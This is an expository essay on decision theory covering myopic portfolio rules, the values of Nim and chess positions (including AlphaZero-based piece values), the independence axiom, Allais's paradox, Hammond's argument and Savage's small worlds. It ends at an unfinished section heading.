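Ferguson and Gilstein proved that the myopic rule is best for logarithmic utility no matter how returns depend on the past. Their proof for power utility assumes that, given what is known at the start of a period, the coming return is independent of earlier returns and of other news that will arrive during the period. The odds may still change from period to period, as long as the investor knows them before she bets. *The Myopic Property in Decision Models* proves a converse for investments with constant returns to scale, in which doubling the stake doubles the proceeds. The myopic rule is guaranteed to be best only for logarithmic utility when returns are serially correlated,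 and only for logarithmic and power utility when they are independent.

### Interest

A wider family of utility functions works in the special case where a safe investment pays no interest. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Horizon Length and Portfolio Risk*, state Mossin's condition in terms of absolute risk tolerance,

T(w) = −u′(w)/u″(w),

where u′ is the slope of the utility function and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. When a bet is only slightly favourable, the amount an investor stakes is roughly proportional to T. With no interest, an investor can safely be myopic if and only if T is a straight line, a + bw. With positive interest, the line must also pass through zero, which leaves only the logarithmic and power functions.

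| Final utility | Risk tolerance | Myopia is safe without interest | Myopia is safe with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln w | w | yes | yes |
| wᶜ/c | w/(1 − c) | yes | yes |
| ln(w − s) | w − s | yes | no |
| −e^(−θw) | 1/θ | yes | no |
| w + ln w | w + w² | no | no |

To see why a straight line matters, suppose the investor can buy a claim to £1 in any event she chooses. Without interest, the prices of the claims for all the possible events add up to £1, so we can use them as weights in an average. Gollier and Zeckhauser prove that her risk tolerance today is the average, with these weights, of her risk tolerance at the levels of final wealth she has planned for. Her wealth today is the same weighted average of those levels. If T is a straight line, its average over the final levels equals its value at their average, which is her wealth today, so her tolerance today is what it would be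 if today were the final day.

The function in the last row of the table fails this test. Gollier and Zeckhauser consider an investor who has 5 units of wealth and can later make one investment, which is equally likely to return a profit of twice her stake or to lose it all. She stakes about 4.13 and ends with either 13.26 or 0.87. The prices give these results weights of one third and two thirds, so her average wealth is still 5. Her risk tolerance would be 189 at the higher level and 1.6 at the lower one, which averages 64.1 with the same weights. Knowing that she can invest later therefore raises her risk tolerance today from 30 to 64.1.

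When money earns interest, the other two functions no longer give a single scale for all periods. An investor with utility ln(w − s) must end with more than s, so she treats only the surplus as available for risk. Let s be £1,000 and her wealth £1,500. Without interest, she has £500 to risk, however many periods remain. If money in the bank earns 5 per cent per period and ten periods remain, £614 will grow to £1,000, so she can risk £886 today. Her scale still has a simple form, but it depends on the interest rate and the time remaining. For the exponential function, −e^(−θw), the best stake without interest is a fixed amount of money. With interest, the proceeds of today's bet will grow before the final day, so the investor must divide her stake by the factor by which they will grow.

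### How realistic the conditions are

Gollier and Zeckhauser call unpredictable returns a crucial assumption of their analysis, and markets do not fully satisfy it. Since the 1980s, financial economists have reported evidence that the returns on shares relative to Treasury bills are partly predictable. If bad years tend to precede good ones, an investor with power utility who is more cautious than the logarithmic investor should take more risk when her horizon is longer. Bodnar, Ivasiuk and colleagues (2023) allowed for predictable returns in *Multi-period power utility optimization under stock return predictability*, so they had to solve Bellman's recursion backward from the final date, which a fixed scale would have made unnecessary.

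The proofs also assume that all the investor's money comes from her investments, but most people have wages too. Merton (1971) showed that an investor who is certain of her future wages, and can borrow against them, should count their present value as part of her wealth. Suppose a logarithmic investor has saved £10,000, will receive £90,000 in wages, and earns no interest. Her scale for savings w is then ln(w + 90,000). On this scale she should exchange her savings for an even chance of £4,000 or £20,000, but on the scale ln w she should not. Two people with the same savings and the same final utility can therefore need different scales if only one of them has a job.

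Because of her wages, the investor is willing to stake £20,000, twice her savings, on the bet with a 0.6 chance of winning. If nobody will lend against her wages, she can't stake more than £10,000, and adding the wages to her savings no longer gives the right scale. *Simple Explicit Formula for Near-Optimal Stochastic Lifestyling* (2018) describes this borrowing limit as typical for pension funds, whose managers can't borrow against future contributions. Uncertain wages are a further complication, since Gollier and Zeckhauser report that risks outside the portfolio can make a long horizon favour either more or less risk.

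In the logarithmic and power cases, a ban on borrowing does not by itself stop one scale from working, because someone with twice the wealth has the same choices at twice the scale. Ferguson and Gilstein's proofs include such a ban. The exponential case needs unlimited borrowing. If θ is 0.001 per pound, the investor wants to stake about £203 on the bet above, whether she has £10,000 or only £100. Ferguson and Gilstein note that this assumption matters little for a rich enough investor.

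Mossin's theorem also restricts the investor's final utility, and it is doubtful that people's preferences fit the restriction. Under logarithmic or power utility, the share of wealth that an investor puts into each kind of asset should not depend on how rich she is. Gollier and Zeckhauser cite figures from Kessler and Wolff in which the poorest fifth of households held over 80 per cent of their wealth in liquid assets and the richest fifth held less than 15 per cent. They take this as evidence against such utility functions. But the same pattern could arise if every household had power utility and some tolerated more risk than others, because those households would have bought more shares and grown richer in the decades when shares did well. Wages and the fixed costs of buying shares could also contribute. The figures do show that one investor's scale cannot be used for everyone.

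### Separate games played side by side

In Mossin's theorem, the scale stays the same when the market's offerings change. Some games have positions whose values stay the same under a much greater change, the addition of any other game.

Nim is a two-player game with heaps of counters. On each turn, a player removes one or more counters from a single heap. A player who cannot move loses. To add two games, we let each player, on her turn, choose one of them to move in. Two positions are equal if replacing one with the other never changes who wins, no matter what other games we add or who starts.

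A heap of 1 and a heap of 2 are together equal to a heap of 3. To prove this, start with heaps of 1, 2 and 3 and no other games. Whatever the first player does, the second can leave two equal heaps:

| First player leaves | Second player leaves |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| 1, 1 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| 1, 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| 1, 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |

From then on she copies each of her opponent's moves in the other heap, so she always has a reply and her opponent runs out of moves first. The second player therefore wins with heaps of 1, 2 and 3, and for the same reason with two heaps of 3.

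Adding a game that the second player wins never changes who wins overall. Whoever had a winning strategy before can keep following it, and answer any move in the added game with the winning reply there. The second player wins two heaps of 3, so adding them to any collection of games G with heaps of 1 and 2 doesn't change the winner. This gives G, one heap of 3, and a group of heaps of 1, 2 and 3. The second player also wins that group, so removing it doesn't change the winner either, and leaves G with a single heap of 3.

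We can reduce any set of Nim heaps to one heap in the same way, by writing the sizes in binary and adding them without carrying. Heaps of 3 and 5, or 011 and 101, give 110, which is a heap of 6. In the 1930s, Roland Sprague and Patrick Grundy independently proved that every position in any finite game of this kind, not just Nim, is equal to some Nim heap, provided both players always have the same moves available.

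These numbers show which positions can replace each other, but not which positions are better. If the rest of the table holds a heap of 3, a player about to move wins with an extra heap of 1 and loses with an extra heap of 3. If the rest of the table holds a heap of 1, she wins with the extra 3 and loses with the extra 1. The order reverses, as it did for the traveller's ticket and cash, so no context-free scale can rank the two heaps. A heap of 3 is still as good as heaps of 1 and 2 together in every context.

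Some positions can be ordered when the two players, Left and Right, have different moves. One position is at least as good for Left as another if substituting it for the other never turns a win for Left into a loss, whatever other positions are in play. A spare move that only Left can use is worth 1, and one that only Right can use is worth −1. Values can also be fractions. Suppose Left can move to a position where neither player can move, while Right can move to a position with one spare move for Left. Two copies of this position balance one spare move for Right, meaning that whoever starts the combined game loses, so each copy is worth ½. Since the parts don't affect one another, we can add these values without counting anything twice.

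The order is only partial. A Nim heap of 1 is neither better nor worse for Left than an empty table. If she moves first, she wins with the heap and loses with the empty table. If she moves second, the results are reversed. Yet both positions are worse for her than a spare move of her own. If Left has a spare move and a heap of 1 is also on the table, she wins whoever starts, because she still has a move after the counter is gone. Single numbers cannot represent this order, because assigning each position a number would rank the heap above, below or level with the empty table, and all three are wrong.

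These values hold alongside any other game, but they also depend on the rule for winning. Under the usual rule, two heaps of 2 are equal to an empty table, because the second player can copy the first player's moves. Under the reverse rule, whoever takes the last counter loses, so a player who cannot move wins. The player to move now wins at an empty table but loses with two heaps of 2. If she removes a whole heap, her opponent takes one counter from the other and leaves her the last one. If she takes a single counter, her opponent removes the untouched heap, with the same result. The two positions therefore differ even with no other game on the table.

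### Chess pieces

Chess players add up points for their pieces, even though the pieces affect one another. The most common system counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. A beginner can use it to see that trading a knight for a rook is usually good.

The standard chess piece values give the wrong ranking in some simple endings. Two knights have 6 points and a rook has 5, but a king and a rook can force checkmate against a lone king, while a king and two knights can checkmate it only if the defender makes a mistake. If a win is worth 1 and a draw 0, the rook is worth 1 here and the two knights are worth 0. An extra pawn can even make the defender lose. The knights may leave a lone king with no legal move, which is a draw by stalemate, but a defender with a pawn may have to move it, which gives the knights time to deliver checkmate.

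Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, measured how much the values of chess pieces depend on the rules. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learns a game only by playing against itself. The researchers trained it separately on ordinary chess and on nine variants, and had it play 10,000 games of each at one second per move. They then looked for the piece values that best predicted the results from the number of pieces alone.

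Their formula for the expected result, with a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, was

tanh(w₀ + Σ wᵢdᵢ).

Here dᵢ is how many more pieces of type i the player has than her opponent, wᵢ is the weight of that type, and w₀ is a constant. The function tanh turns any total into a number between −1 and 1. Tomašev and colleagues chose the weights that minimized the average squared error, then divided them by the weight of a pawn so that a pawn always counts as 1. The table gives the results for ordinary chess and six of the variants.

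| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate is a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can also move back | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns can move two squares from their second or third rank | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
| Pawns can move two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
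| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The values for ordinary chess are close to the traditional ones, although the method uses no human knowledge of what pieces are worth. The values change most in variants where pawns gain new moves. A knight is worth clearly more than two pawns in ordinary chess, but slightly less if pawns can move sideways. Tomašev and colleagues observed that AlphaZero often exchanged a knight for two pawns in this variant. A player who used the traditional values there would misjudge the exchange.

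Every number is a multiple of a pawn's value, so most of the fall in the last two rows probably reflects stronger pawns rather than weaker pieces. A queen is worth about three knights in ordinary chess and a little over three in both of those variants. The rook does lose value relative to the knight, falling from 1.85 knights in ordinary chess to 1.59 if pawns can always move two squares and 1.66 if they can move sideways.

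The variant in which stalemate wins shows that these averages reveal little about particular endings. Two knights can force stalemate against a lone king, so this rule turns a drawn ending into a win. Yet the estimated value of a knight falls slightly, from 3.05 to 2.95. Endings with two knights against a bare king are too rare to affect the average much. The pawn may well gain more from the new rule than the knight does, because under the normal rules stalemate saves the defender in many endings with a single extra pawn.

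Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating their piece values as a gold standard. Piece values vary with the position and the stage of the game, and AlphaZero's games are longer than human ones. The method also measures how well extra pieces predict a win, which is not quite the same as how much they contribute to it. A player who is already winning tends to capture more, which makes the captured pieces look more valuable. A strong player gives up a piece only when she gets something in return, such as an attack on the king, which makes the piece look less valuable.

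Even where the points rank positions correctly, they don't rank gambles correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that a pawn's weight in the formula is 0.2 and the constant is 0. Being a rook ahead then has an expected result of 0.81, and being two rooks ahead has 0.98. A player who is one rook ahead considers a line that is equally likely to win a second rook or lose her advantage. The line leaves her average points unchanged but reduces her expected result from 0.81 to 0.49. Her opponent, who is a rook behind, would gain just as much from the same gamble. For a similar reason, chess players who are ahead often simplify the position, while those behind look for complications.

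AlphaZero uses a neural network to estimate the expected result from the whole position, without counting pieces, and refines the estimate by searching through possible continuations. Human players also adjust the standard point values of pieces to fit the position. For instance, they commonly add something for having both bishops, which makes a bishop's value depend on whether its partner is still on the board. The points still save work because most of these adjustments are small in ordinary positions and the exceptions are often easy to recognize. For example, a player can easily notice when an exchange would leave two knights against a bare king, an ending in which the knights cannot force checkmate.

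## Gambles over intermediate states

Chess points can rank positions correctly and still give the wrong value for a gamble between them. Averaging instrumental values gives the right value for many gambles, because these values are already averages of final utility. If the traveller's ticket is worth 0.9 and her cash is worth 0.6, an even chance of one or the other should be worth 0.75. But the average can be wrong if she has to act before she learns which she will get, or if she cares about what would have happened had chance gone the other way.

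### The independence axiom

Suppose someone prefers lottery L to lottery M, and we mix each with a third lottery N. With probability p she gets L in the first mixture and M in the second, and otherwise she gets N in both. The independence axiom requires her to prefer the first mixture to the second, for every N and every p above 0. If she is indifferent between L and M, she must also be indifferent between the mixtures.

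The usual defence of the axiom is that only one outcome of a lottery occurs, so the outcomes can't affect each other's value. Butter makes bread worth more, but someone who gets one or the other on a coin flip never has both.

The axiom allows each prize to have a single utility, given three further assumptions: the agent can compare any two lotteries, her comparisons are transitive, and for every prize there is some chance of the best prize (and otherwise the worst) that she likes exactly as much. That chance can serve as the prize's utility. The agent with utilities of 0 for no ice cream, 5 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate likes vanilla exactly as much as a 5/8 chance of chocolate, so on a scale from 0 to 1 vanilla has a utility of 0.625.

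Suppose a lottery gives vanilla with probability 0.4, chocolate with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. By independence, the agent will like the lottery just as much if we replace the vanilla with a 0.625 chance of chocolate. The total chance of chocolate is then 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.35, which is the lottery's expected utility. Any other lottery reduces to a chance of chocolate in the same way. Without independence, the right replacement for vanilla might depend on what else the lottery contained, and one number for vanilla would not be enough.

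The prizes in this construction are final outcomes. If they are intermediate states instead, the agent may have to act after accepting the lottery but before learning the result.

### Acting before the result is known

Suppose a worker must train for job A or job B, and only one of them will be open to her. Getting a job she has trained for is worth 1, and getting the other is worth 0. If she knows before training that A will be open, she trains for A, so that prospect is worth 1. The prospect of B is also worth 1, since she would train for B. But if a fair coin will decide after her training, she has an even chance of a match whichever job she trains for, so the prospect is worth only 0.5.

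No utilities for "A is open" and "B is open" give this result. The two certain prospects are equally good, so their utilities must be equal. The expected utility of an even gamble between them is the average of the two, so the gamble would have to be as good as either certain prospect, but it is worth half as much.

Her preferences can even violate independence. If a match in job B is worth only 0.9, she prefers a certain opening in A to a certain opening in B. Independence requires her to keep this preference when each option is mixed equally with a certain opening in B. The first mixture is an even chance of A or B, for which she would train for A and expect 0.5. The second is B for certain, which is worth 0.9. Replacing half of her chance of B with a chance of the better job makes her worse off, which looks perverse, but she maximizes expected final utility throughout. The usual defence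 of independence does not apply because, although the two openings never occur together, both affect the training she chooses beforehand.

To see the general pattern, let x₁, x₂ and so on be the possible intermediate results, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Let U(a, xᵢ) be the final utility she can expect if she has taken action a and the result is xᵢ. If she must act first, the gamble is worth

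W(p) = maxₐ Σ pᵢ · U(a, xᵢ).

For any one action, the sum is linear in the probabilities. The agent chooses the action with the highest sum. The maximum of several linear functions is convex, so its graph never rises above a line segment joining two of its points. When both matches are worth 1 and A is open with probability p, the worker's maximum is the larger of p and 1 − p. Its graph is a V with its lowest point at p = 0.5.

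The proof takes one step. Mix two gambles, p and q, with weights t and 1 − t. Whichever action is best for the mixture earns at most W(p) when p applies and at most W(q) when q applies, so

W(tp + (1 − t)q) ≤ tW(p) + (1 − t)W(q).

The right-hand side is what the agent could expect if she learned before acting which of the two gambles applied. The difference between the two sides is therefore the value of learning this early, which is 0.5 for the worker. The morning's news had the same kind of value for the traveller at the ticket counter. A compromise can reduce the difference. If a general course is worth 0.7 in either job, the worker takes it whenever the chance of A is between 0.3 and 0.7. The even gamble is then worth 0.7, still less than the 1 each certain opening is worth.

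Mossin pointed out this problem in 1969, and Spence and Zeckhauser analyzed it in 1972 for people who must decide how much to spend before they know their income. Kreps and Porteus returned to it in 1979, and Machina did so in 1984 in *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences*. Preferences over gambles are "induced" when they come from final utilities together with a decision the agent has to make before learning the gamble's outcome.

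An observer may not see that decision. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, describe a student who has to choose a house and whose place at a school depends partly on how another student ranks the schools. Suppose her favourite school is worth 10 to her if she lives near it and 7 if she does not, and a second school is worth 6 or 2. Each is equally likely to be the best she can get. If she learns which it is before choosing a house, she can live near it, and her expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Otherwise she does best to live near the second school, which gives 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.5. Learning early is therefore worth 1.5 to her, though it would never change which school she asks for.

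The hidden action can also be mental. Comparing two schools carefully takes effort, and the student wastes it if only one school will admit her. Running the same allocation a month earlier wouldn't help, because she would still have to rank the schools before knowing whether her ranking mattered. To avoid the waste, she would have to learn the other student's ranking before comparing the schools. Ergin and Sarver prove that, under some further conditions, one can represent any preference for early resolution as if the person took a hidden action. So when someone wants to know a result early, her choices among gambles may not reveal whether she values the knowledge for itself or has a use for it.

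A gamble that resolves late is still worth the average of its results' values if one action is best for every result with positive probability, because learning the result early would not change what the agent does. Suppose the logarithmic investor knows that a tax will take the same share of everything she owns, but not how large a share. The tax multiplies her wealth by a factor, which only adds a constant to her utility, so she invests the same way whatever rate she expects. If no single action is best for every possible result, any action the agent takes will be worse than the best one for at least one result, so the gamble is worth less than the average of its results' values.

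If the gamble resolves before the worker acts, she can take the best action for each result, so averaging theoutcomes' values always gives the right value for the gamble. She can also treat an unresolved gamble as an intermediate state. "Either job may be open, and I will find out after training" then has a value of 0.5, which she can use in any gamble that resolves before she trains. But she needs a separate number for every probability that A will be open, so she needs infinitely many numbers instead of one for each of the two jobs.

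### Replacing a branch by its value

If every gamble resolves before the next choice, backward induction reduces each later part of a decision tree to a number. Decision theorists call this folding back the tree, and an expected-utility maximizer can always do it.

To prove it, take a plan that reaches some branch with probability p and otherwise leads to a lottery N. If the agent's choices in the branch give her lottery L, the plan has an expected utility of

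p · EU(L) + (1 − p) · EU(N).

Her choices in the branch affect the formula only through EU(L). If p is positive, the best plan must therefore include the best lottery available in the branch, which is the one she would choose if she had started there. For the same reason, we can replace the branch with a single prize of utility EU(L) without changing the value of any plan. Repeating this from the last choices to the first folds back the whole tree.

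Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to independence in 1953. Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, presents it as two choices that depend on a draw from 100 tickets. In the first, the person chooses between A and B, and in the second between C and D:

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
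| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people choose B, which is certain, over A. They also choose C over D, because a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize seems worth taking. No utilities for the three prizes fit both choices. Preferring B to A requires

0.11 · u($1 million) > 0.10 · u($5 million) + 0.01 · u($0),

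since tickets 1 to 89 add the same amount to both sides. Preferring C to D requires the reverse.

Late resolution can produce exactly this pattern. Suppose the draw is next month, and the person must decide today whether to give up her job. If she keeps the job, her utilities for winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 1.5. If she gives it up, they are −10, 1.5 and 2. With A or B she would give up the job, and her expected utility would be 1.435 with A and 1.5 with B, so she prefers B. With C or D she would keep the job, and her expected utility would be 0.15 with C and 0.11 with D, so she prefers C. If she could wait for the draw before deciding about her job, A would be worth 1.535 and B 1.5, and she would choose A and C. Late resolution does not explain why people make Allais's choices when nothing depends on the date of the draw.

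The choices become trees if the person first learns whether the ticket is among the first 89. If it is, she gets $1 million in the first tree and nothing in the second. If it isn't, which has a probability of 0.11, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The two trees are the same from that point on. If she considers only what can still happen, she will make the same choice in both, which gives her A and C or B and D, but never B and C.

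Thoma calls the person Frieda and supposes that she takes the certain million when she reaches the choice. In the second tree, this amounts to lottery D, though at the start she would have chosen C. Folding back leads to the plan she prefers at the start only in the first tree. For Frieda, the value of a plan for the later choice depends on what she would have received if one of the first 89 tickets had come up.

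### Hammond's argument

The economist Peter Hammond holds that an agent should judge a decision only by what lies ahead, and that this leads to the independence axiom. He presented the argument in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). In simplified form, it has four premises:

1. The consequences at the ends of a tree include everything that matters.
2. The agent has a rule of behaviour for every finite tree with these consequences, provided that every branch at a chance node has a positive probability.
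3. When she reaches a decision inside a tree, she behaves as if the remaining part were the whole tree.
4. If two trees make the same lotteries over consequences available, her behaviour in both leads to the same ones.

Independence follows from considering a tree that leads with probability p to a choice between L and M, and otherwise to N. By the third premise, she chooses L in this tree exactly when she would choose L over M on their own. By the fourth, the result must be the same as if she had chosen at the start between the mixture of L with N and the mixture of M with N. She therefore prefers L to M exactly when she prefers the first mixture to the second.

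The restriction to positive probabilities is essential. If the agent had zero probability of reaching a choice, nothing she did there would change the lottery she faced at the start. The fourth premise would then permit every option, and by the third premise she could choose any option in any tree.

*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) presents the argument in terms of mistakes the agent could have foreseen. It borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would raise the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems small, but if he already owned the car, he would not pay $93.85 for a radio. He would end up with the same goods and the same bill whether he bought the radio with the car or afterwards, so he has made an error in at least one of the two decision trees.

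Hammond asks when comparisons between pairs of consequences can guide behaviour in every finite tree without predictable mistakes of this kind. He proves that they can if and only if they are complete and transitive, satisfy independence, and meet a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, which covers events without known probabilities. Under this principle, someone who would prefer one act to another whether or not an event occurs must prefer it before she knows. If the comparisons are also continuous, expected utility follows under some further conditions.

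The case without known probabilities also has a well-known exception, due to Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, but would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". The blue balls pay the same in both bets of each pair. If someone with these preferences first learned that the ball drawn was not blue, she would face the same choice between red and green in both cases, just as Frieda faces the same choice in both of her trees. Hill (2020) argues that economists have stated the demand for consistency over time wrongly, and that a better statement removes its conflict with preferences like these.

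An agent who keeps Allais's preferences must reject the third or the fourth premise. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, distinguish three kinds of agent who do so. In the second tree, a myopic Frieda plans to gamble on the $5 million and then takes the certain million when she gets the chance. A sophisticated Frieda predicts that she will take the million and makes her earlier choices accordingly. A resolute Frieda plans to gamble and carries out the plan.

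The first two end up worse off because of their later behaviour. Suppose that, before the draw, someone offers to bind the sophisticated Frieda to the gamble for $100. She knows that otherwise she will end up with D, and she prefers C to D even if C costs her $100, so she pays. But if she had refused the offer and chosen the gamble herself, she would have had C for nothing, leaving her $100 better off whichever ticket came up. The myopic Frieda sees no need to pay, because she wrongly expects to keep to her plan, and she ends up with the lottery she rejected at the start.

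### One treat and two children

Machina's best-known objection, from 1989, concerns a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children who want it. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them. Diamond had described a similar case in 1967. The mother prefers a mixture to both of its parts, which independence forbids. Late resolution can't explain this case because, by the inequality above, an even gamble between two equally good results can be worth less than either of them, but never more.

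Suppose the girl wins the toss. If the mother considers only what lies ahead, she faces the same choice as before. She can give the treat to either child or toss the coin again, and she prefers to toss. The same reasoning applies after every toss, so neither child ever gets the treat. Machina's mother gives it to the girl, because the boy has had his chance. On Machina's view, a risk that the agent has already borne still counts, even though the bad result did not occur.

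Verbeek, in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, argues that the mother must violate either the assumption that only considerations that matter to her values should affect her choice or the assumption that she should look forward when she chooses. If the toss does matter to her values, the natural reply is that it belongs in the description of the outcome.

If "a child gets the treat after winning a fair toss" has a utility of 1.1 and "a child gets the treat without one" has a utility of 1, then tossing the coin is worth 1.1 and handing over the treat at once is worth 1. After the girl has won, giving her the treat is worth 1.1. A second toss cannot improve on that, and it would make things worse if the girl minded losing a treat she had already won. The mother's preferences now satisfy independence, and she need only look ahead, because the future outcomes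 are what Sen calls comprehensive outcomes, which here include whether the child won a fair toss.

Regret works similarly for Allais's choices. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.3, and winning nothing after turning down a certain million has a utility of −3, the person now prefers B, worth 1, to A, worth 0.89 + 0.13 − 0.03 = 0.99. She also prefers C, worth 0.13, to D, worth 0.11, because neither of those options is a certain million. In the second tree, however, she does have a certain million to turn down if she reaches the choice. Planning to gamble there is worth 0.13 − 0.03 = 0.10, and planning to take the million is worth 0.11, so she plans to take it and does. She may still pay to bind herself to C before the draw, but the payment lets her gamble without having to turn down a certain million, and it is no longer true that she is worse off whichever ticket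 comes up.

Hammond agrees that regret is part of the consequence, but this makes his second premise harder to defend. "The girl gets the treat after winning a fair toss" can't be the outcome of a tree that contains no toss, and "nothing, after turning down a certain million" can't be the outcome if nobody offered a million. Hammond's proof uses every tree that one could build from the consequences, including trees like these. Redescribing outcomes therefore protects the independence axiom from counterexamples, but it also removes some of the cases from which Hammond derives the axiom.

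It is also unclear where redescribing outcomes should stop, since describing them in enough detail can excuse any pattern of choice. Thoma adds that someone might care only about money and still make Allais's choices. Redescribing this person's outcomes in terms of regret would attribute a concern that the person does not have.

Bradley and Stefánsson offer a more specific account, in which people value chances in their own right as well as for what they may lead to. If a 50% chance of the treat is more than half as valuable to a child as the treat itself, tossing a coin has more total value than simply giving the treat to one child. For example, if a chance p has a value of √p, the coin toss is worth about 0.71 to each child, or 1.41 in total, while giving the treat to one child is worth 1. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to add the chances to the description of the outcomes or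 to give up the axiom. They argue that valuing chances in this way is reasonable, and that in the right circumstances it justifies an agent in considering more than what lies ahead.

Game theorists face the same question about outcomes whenever they assign a utility to the end of each course of play. Someone walking out of an argument with a friend may want to slam the door if he believes she would have shouted at him had he stayed, and to close it quietly if he believes she would have kept calm. The course of play is the same in both cases, because he leaves before she can do either. A utility function can represent his preferences only if the outcome includes what she would have done.

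Even when the outcomes include everything a player cares about, assigning a utility to each one assumes slightly more than that only outcomes matter. Suppose a player has three strategies. The first leads to outcome P if Ben goes up and to Q if he goes down. Whatever Ben does, the second leads to R if Ann goes left, and the third leads to S if Ann goes right. Each remaining combination leads to its own distinct outcome. If the player is sure that Ann will go right, she is indifferent between the first strategy and the third, whatever Ben does. If she is sure that Ann will go left, she prefers the first strategy to the second if Ben goes up, and the second to the first if he goes down.

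The first two comparisons require P, Q and S to have the same utility, while the others require P to be better than R and R to be better than Q. No utilities for the outcomes can satisfy all of these comparisons. Yet each time she compares two strategies, she may consider only the probabilities of their outcomes. Different beliefs about Ann and Ben always give different outcome probabilities for at least one of the two strategies, so she never ranks the same pair of lotteries in two ways.

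Such cases need at least three players, some of whom can't see every earlier move. Suppose the player maximizes expected utility over strategies for any given belief, and no strategy is at least as good as another under every belief and better under some. Then caring only about outcomes is enough to guarantee a utility for each outcome if everyone sees all earlier moves, if there are only two players and they forget nothing, or if the player has only two strategies.

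### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which an agent adopts the plan she likes best at the start and then carries it out. This lets Frieda keep Allais's preferences without paying anyone $100. In the second tree, she refuses the offer to bind her and chooses the gamble when the time comes. But by then she would rather have the certain million, and it is not obvious why her earlier preference should override the one she has when she chooses.

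Thoma argues that the answer depends on what we count as Frieda's ends. Her ends may include her preferences between lotteries. If only the lotteries still open to her count, she should take the million, and we can't criticize her for it by pointing to a lottery no longer available. If the lotteries she faced at the start still count, she should stick to the gamble, and we can't criticize her for ignoring what she now prefers. Hammond's argument needs both criticisms, but each relies on a different view of her ends. Counting both sets of preferences would give her a reason to compromise between them, but no reason to change them so that they agree.

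This way of defining ends has another drawback. Someone who wants certainty for its own sake could choose a sure prize over a lottery whose every result is better. If her desire for certainty counts as one of her ends, we can't call the choice a mistake, although most critics of expected utility would want to call it one.

The other possibility is that only final outcomes count as ends. Then paying the $100 is a real mistake, because it leaves Frieda with less money whatever happens. But she can avoid the mistake without satisfying independence. Thoma imagines the Cookie Monster, who cares only about how many cookies he eats and likes them all equally. He can keep 40 cookies or exchange them for a coin toss that gives him either 100 or none. Thoma thinks either choice is reasonable, since it isn't clear which better serves his desire for cookies. If so, Frieda's preference for the certain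 million is also optional, and she does nothing wrong by acting against it to avoid a loss.

Thoma concludes that no single account of ends shows both that Frieda is irrational and that she can become rational only by adopting independence. A defender of expected utility will probably object to the Cookie Monster example. If the Cookie Monster likes every cookie equally, the toss gives him 50 on average, and the defender could say that preferring a certain 40 shows he does not really like them equally. But this assumes that valuing a gamble must mean weighting the strength of the desire for each outcome by its probability, which is close to what the independence axiom was supposed to establish. Thoma puts the burden of proof on those who think rationality requires more than avoiding extreme attitudes to risk and never choosing an option that is worse whatever happens.

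A resolute agent gives up some of the convenience of folding back a tree. Frieda should take the certain million in the first tree and gamble in the second, though her options, their probabilities and her final utilities for money are the same in both. To decide, she has to remember what the first 89 tickets would have paid.

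## Treating an intermediate state as an outcome

Folding back a decision tree starts from the outcomes at the ends of its branches, but in practice these are rarely final. A traveller deciding what to pack may write "has an umbrella" at the end of a branch and give it a number, even though an umbrella is useful only for what happens later. The number can mislead her if something else in the tree affects what happens later.

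### Small worlds

Savage met this problem while building a theory of choice for people who aren't given probabilities. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), first published in 1954, describes a decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state is one way the world might be, a consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, a man making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl results in a six-egg omelet if it is good and five ruined eggs if it is rotten. He can also break it into a saucer first, which leaves him a saucer to wash, or throw it away.

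After ruining five eggs, the man must still find another breakfast and calm his wife, so the ruined eggs are not a final outcome. Savage deals with this by listing more acts, such as "break it into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong". A chain of decisions then becomes a single choice of a policy. Like Bellman, Savage thought that complete plans demand too much, whether for a whole life or a picnic. People therefore plan ahead only within what he called a small world. He could give no general rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice was a matter of judgment and experience.

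A small world is a coarse description of a larger one, the grand world. Each state of the small world covers many states of the grand world, and each of its consequences is an act in the grand world. For example, someone who wins a car in a lottery still doesn't know what will come of owning it. A cash prize is more complicated because the winner can choose among many purchases, but Savage lets the best one stand for all of them. The utility of a small-world consequence is then the expected utility of the corresponding grand-world act, which is its instrumental value.

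### An umbrella as a prize

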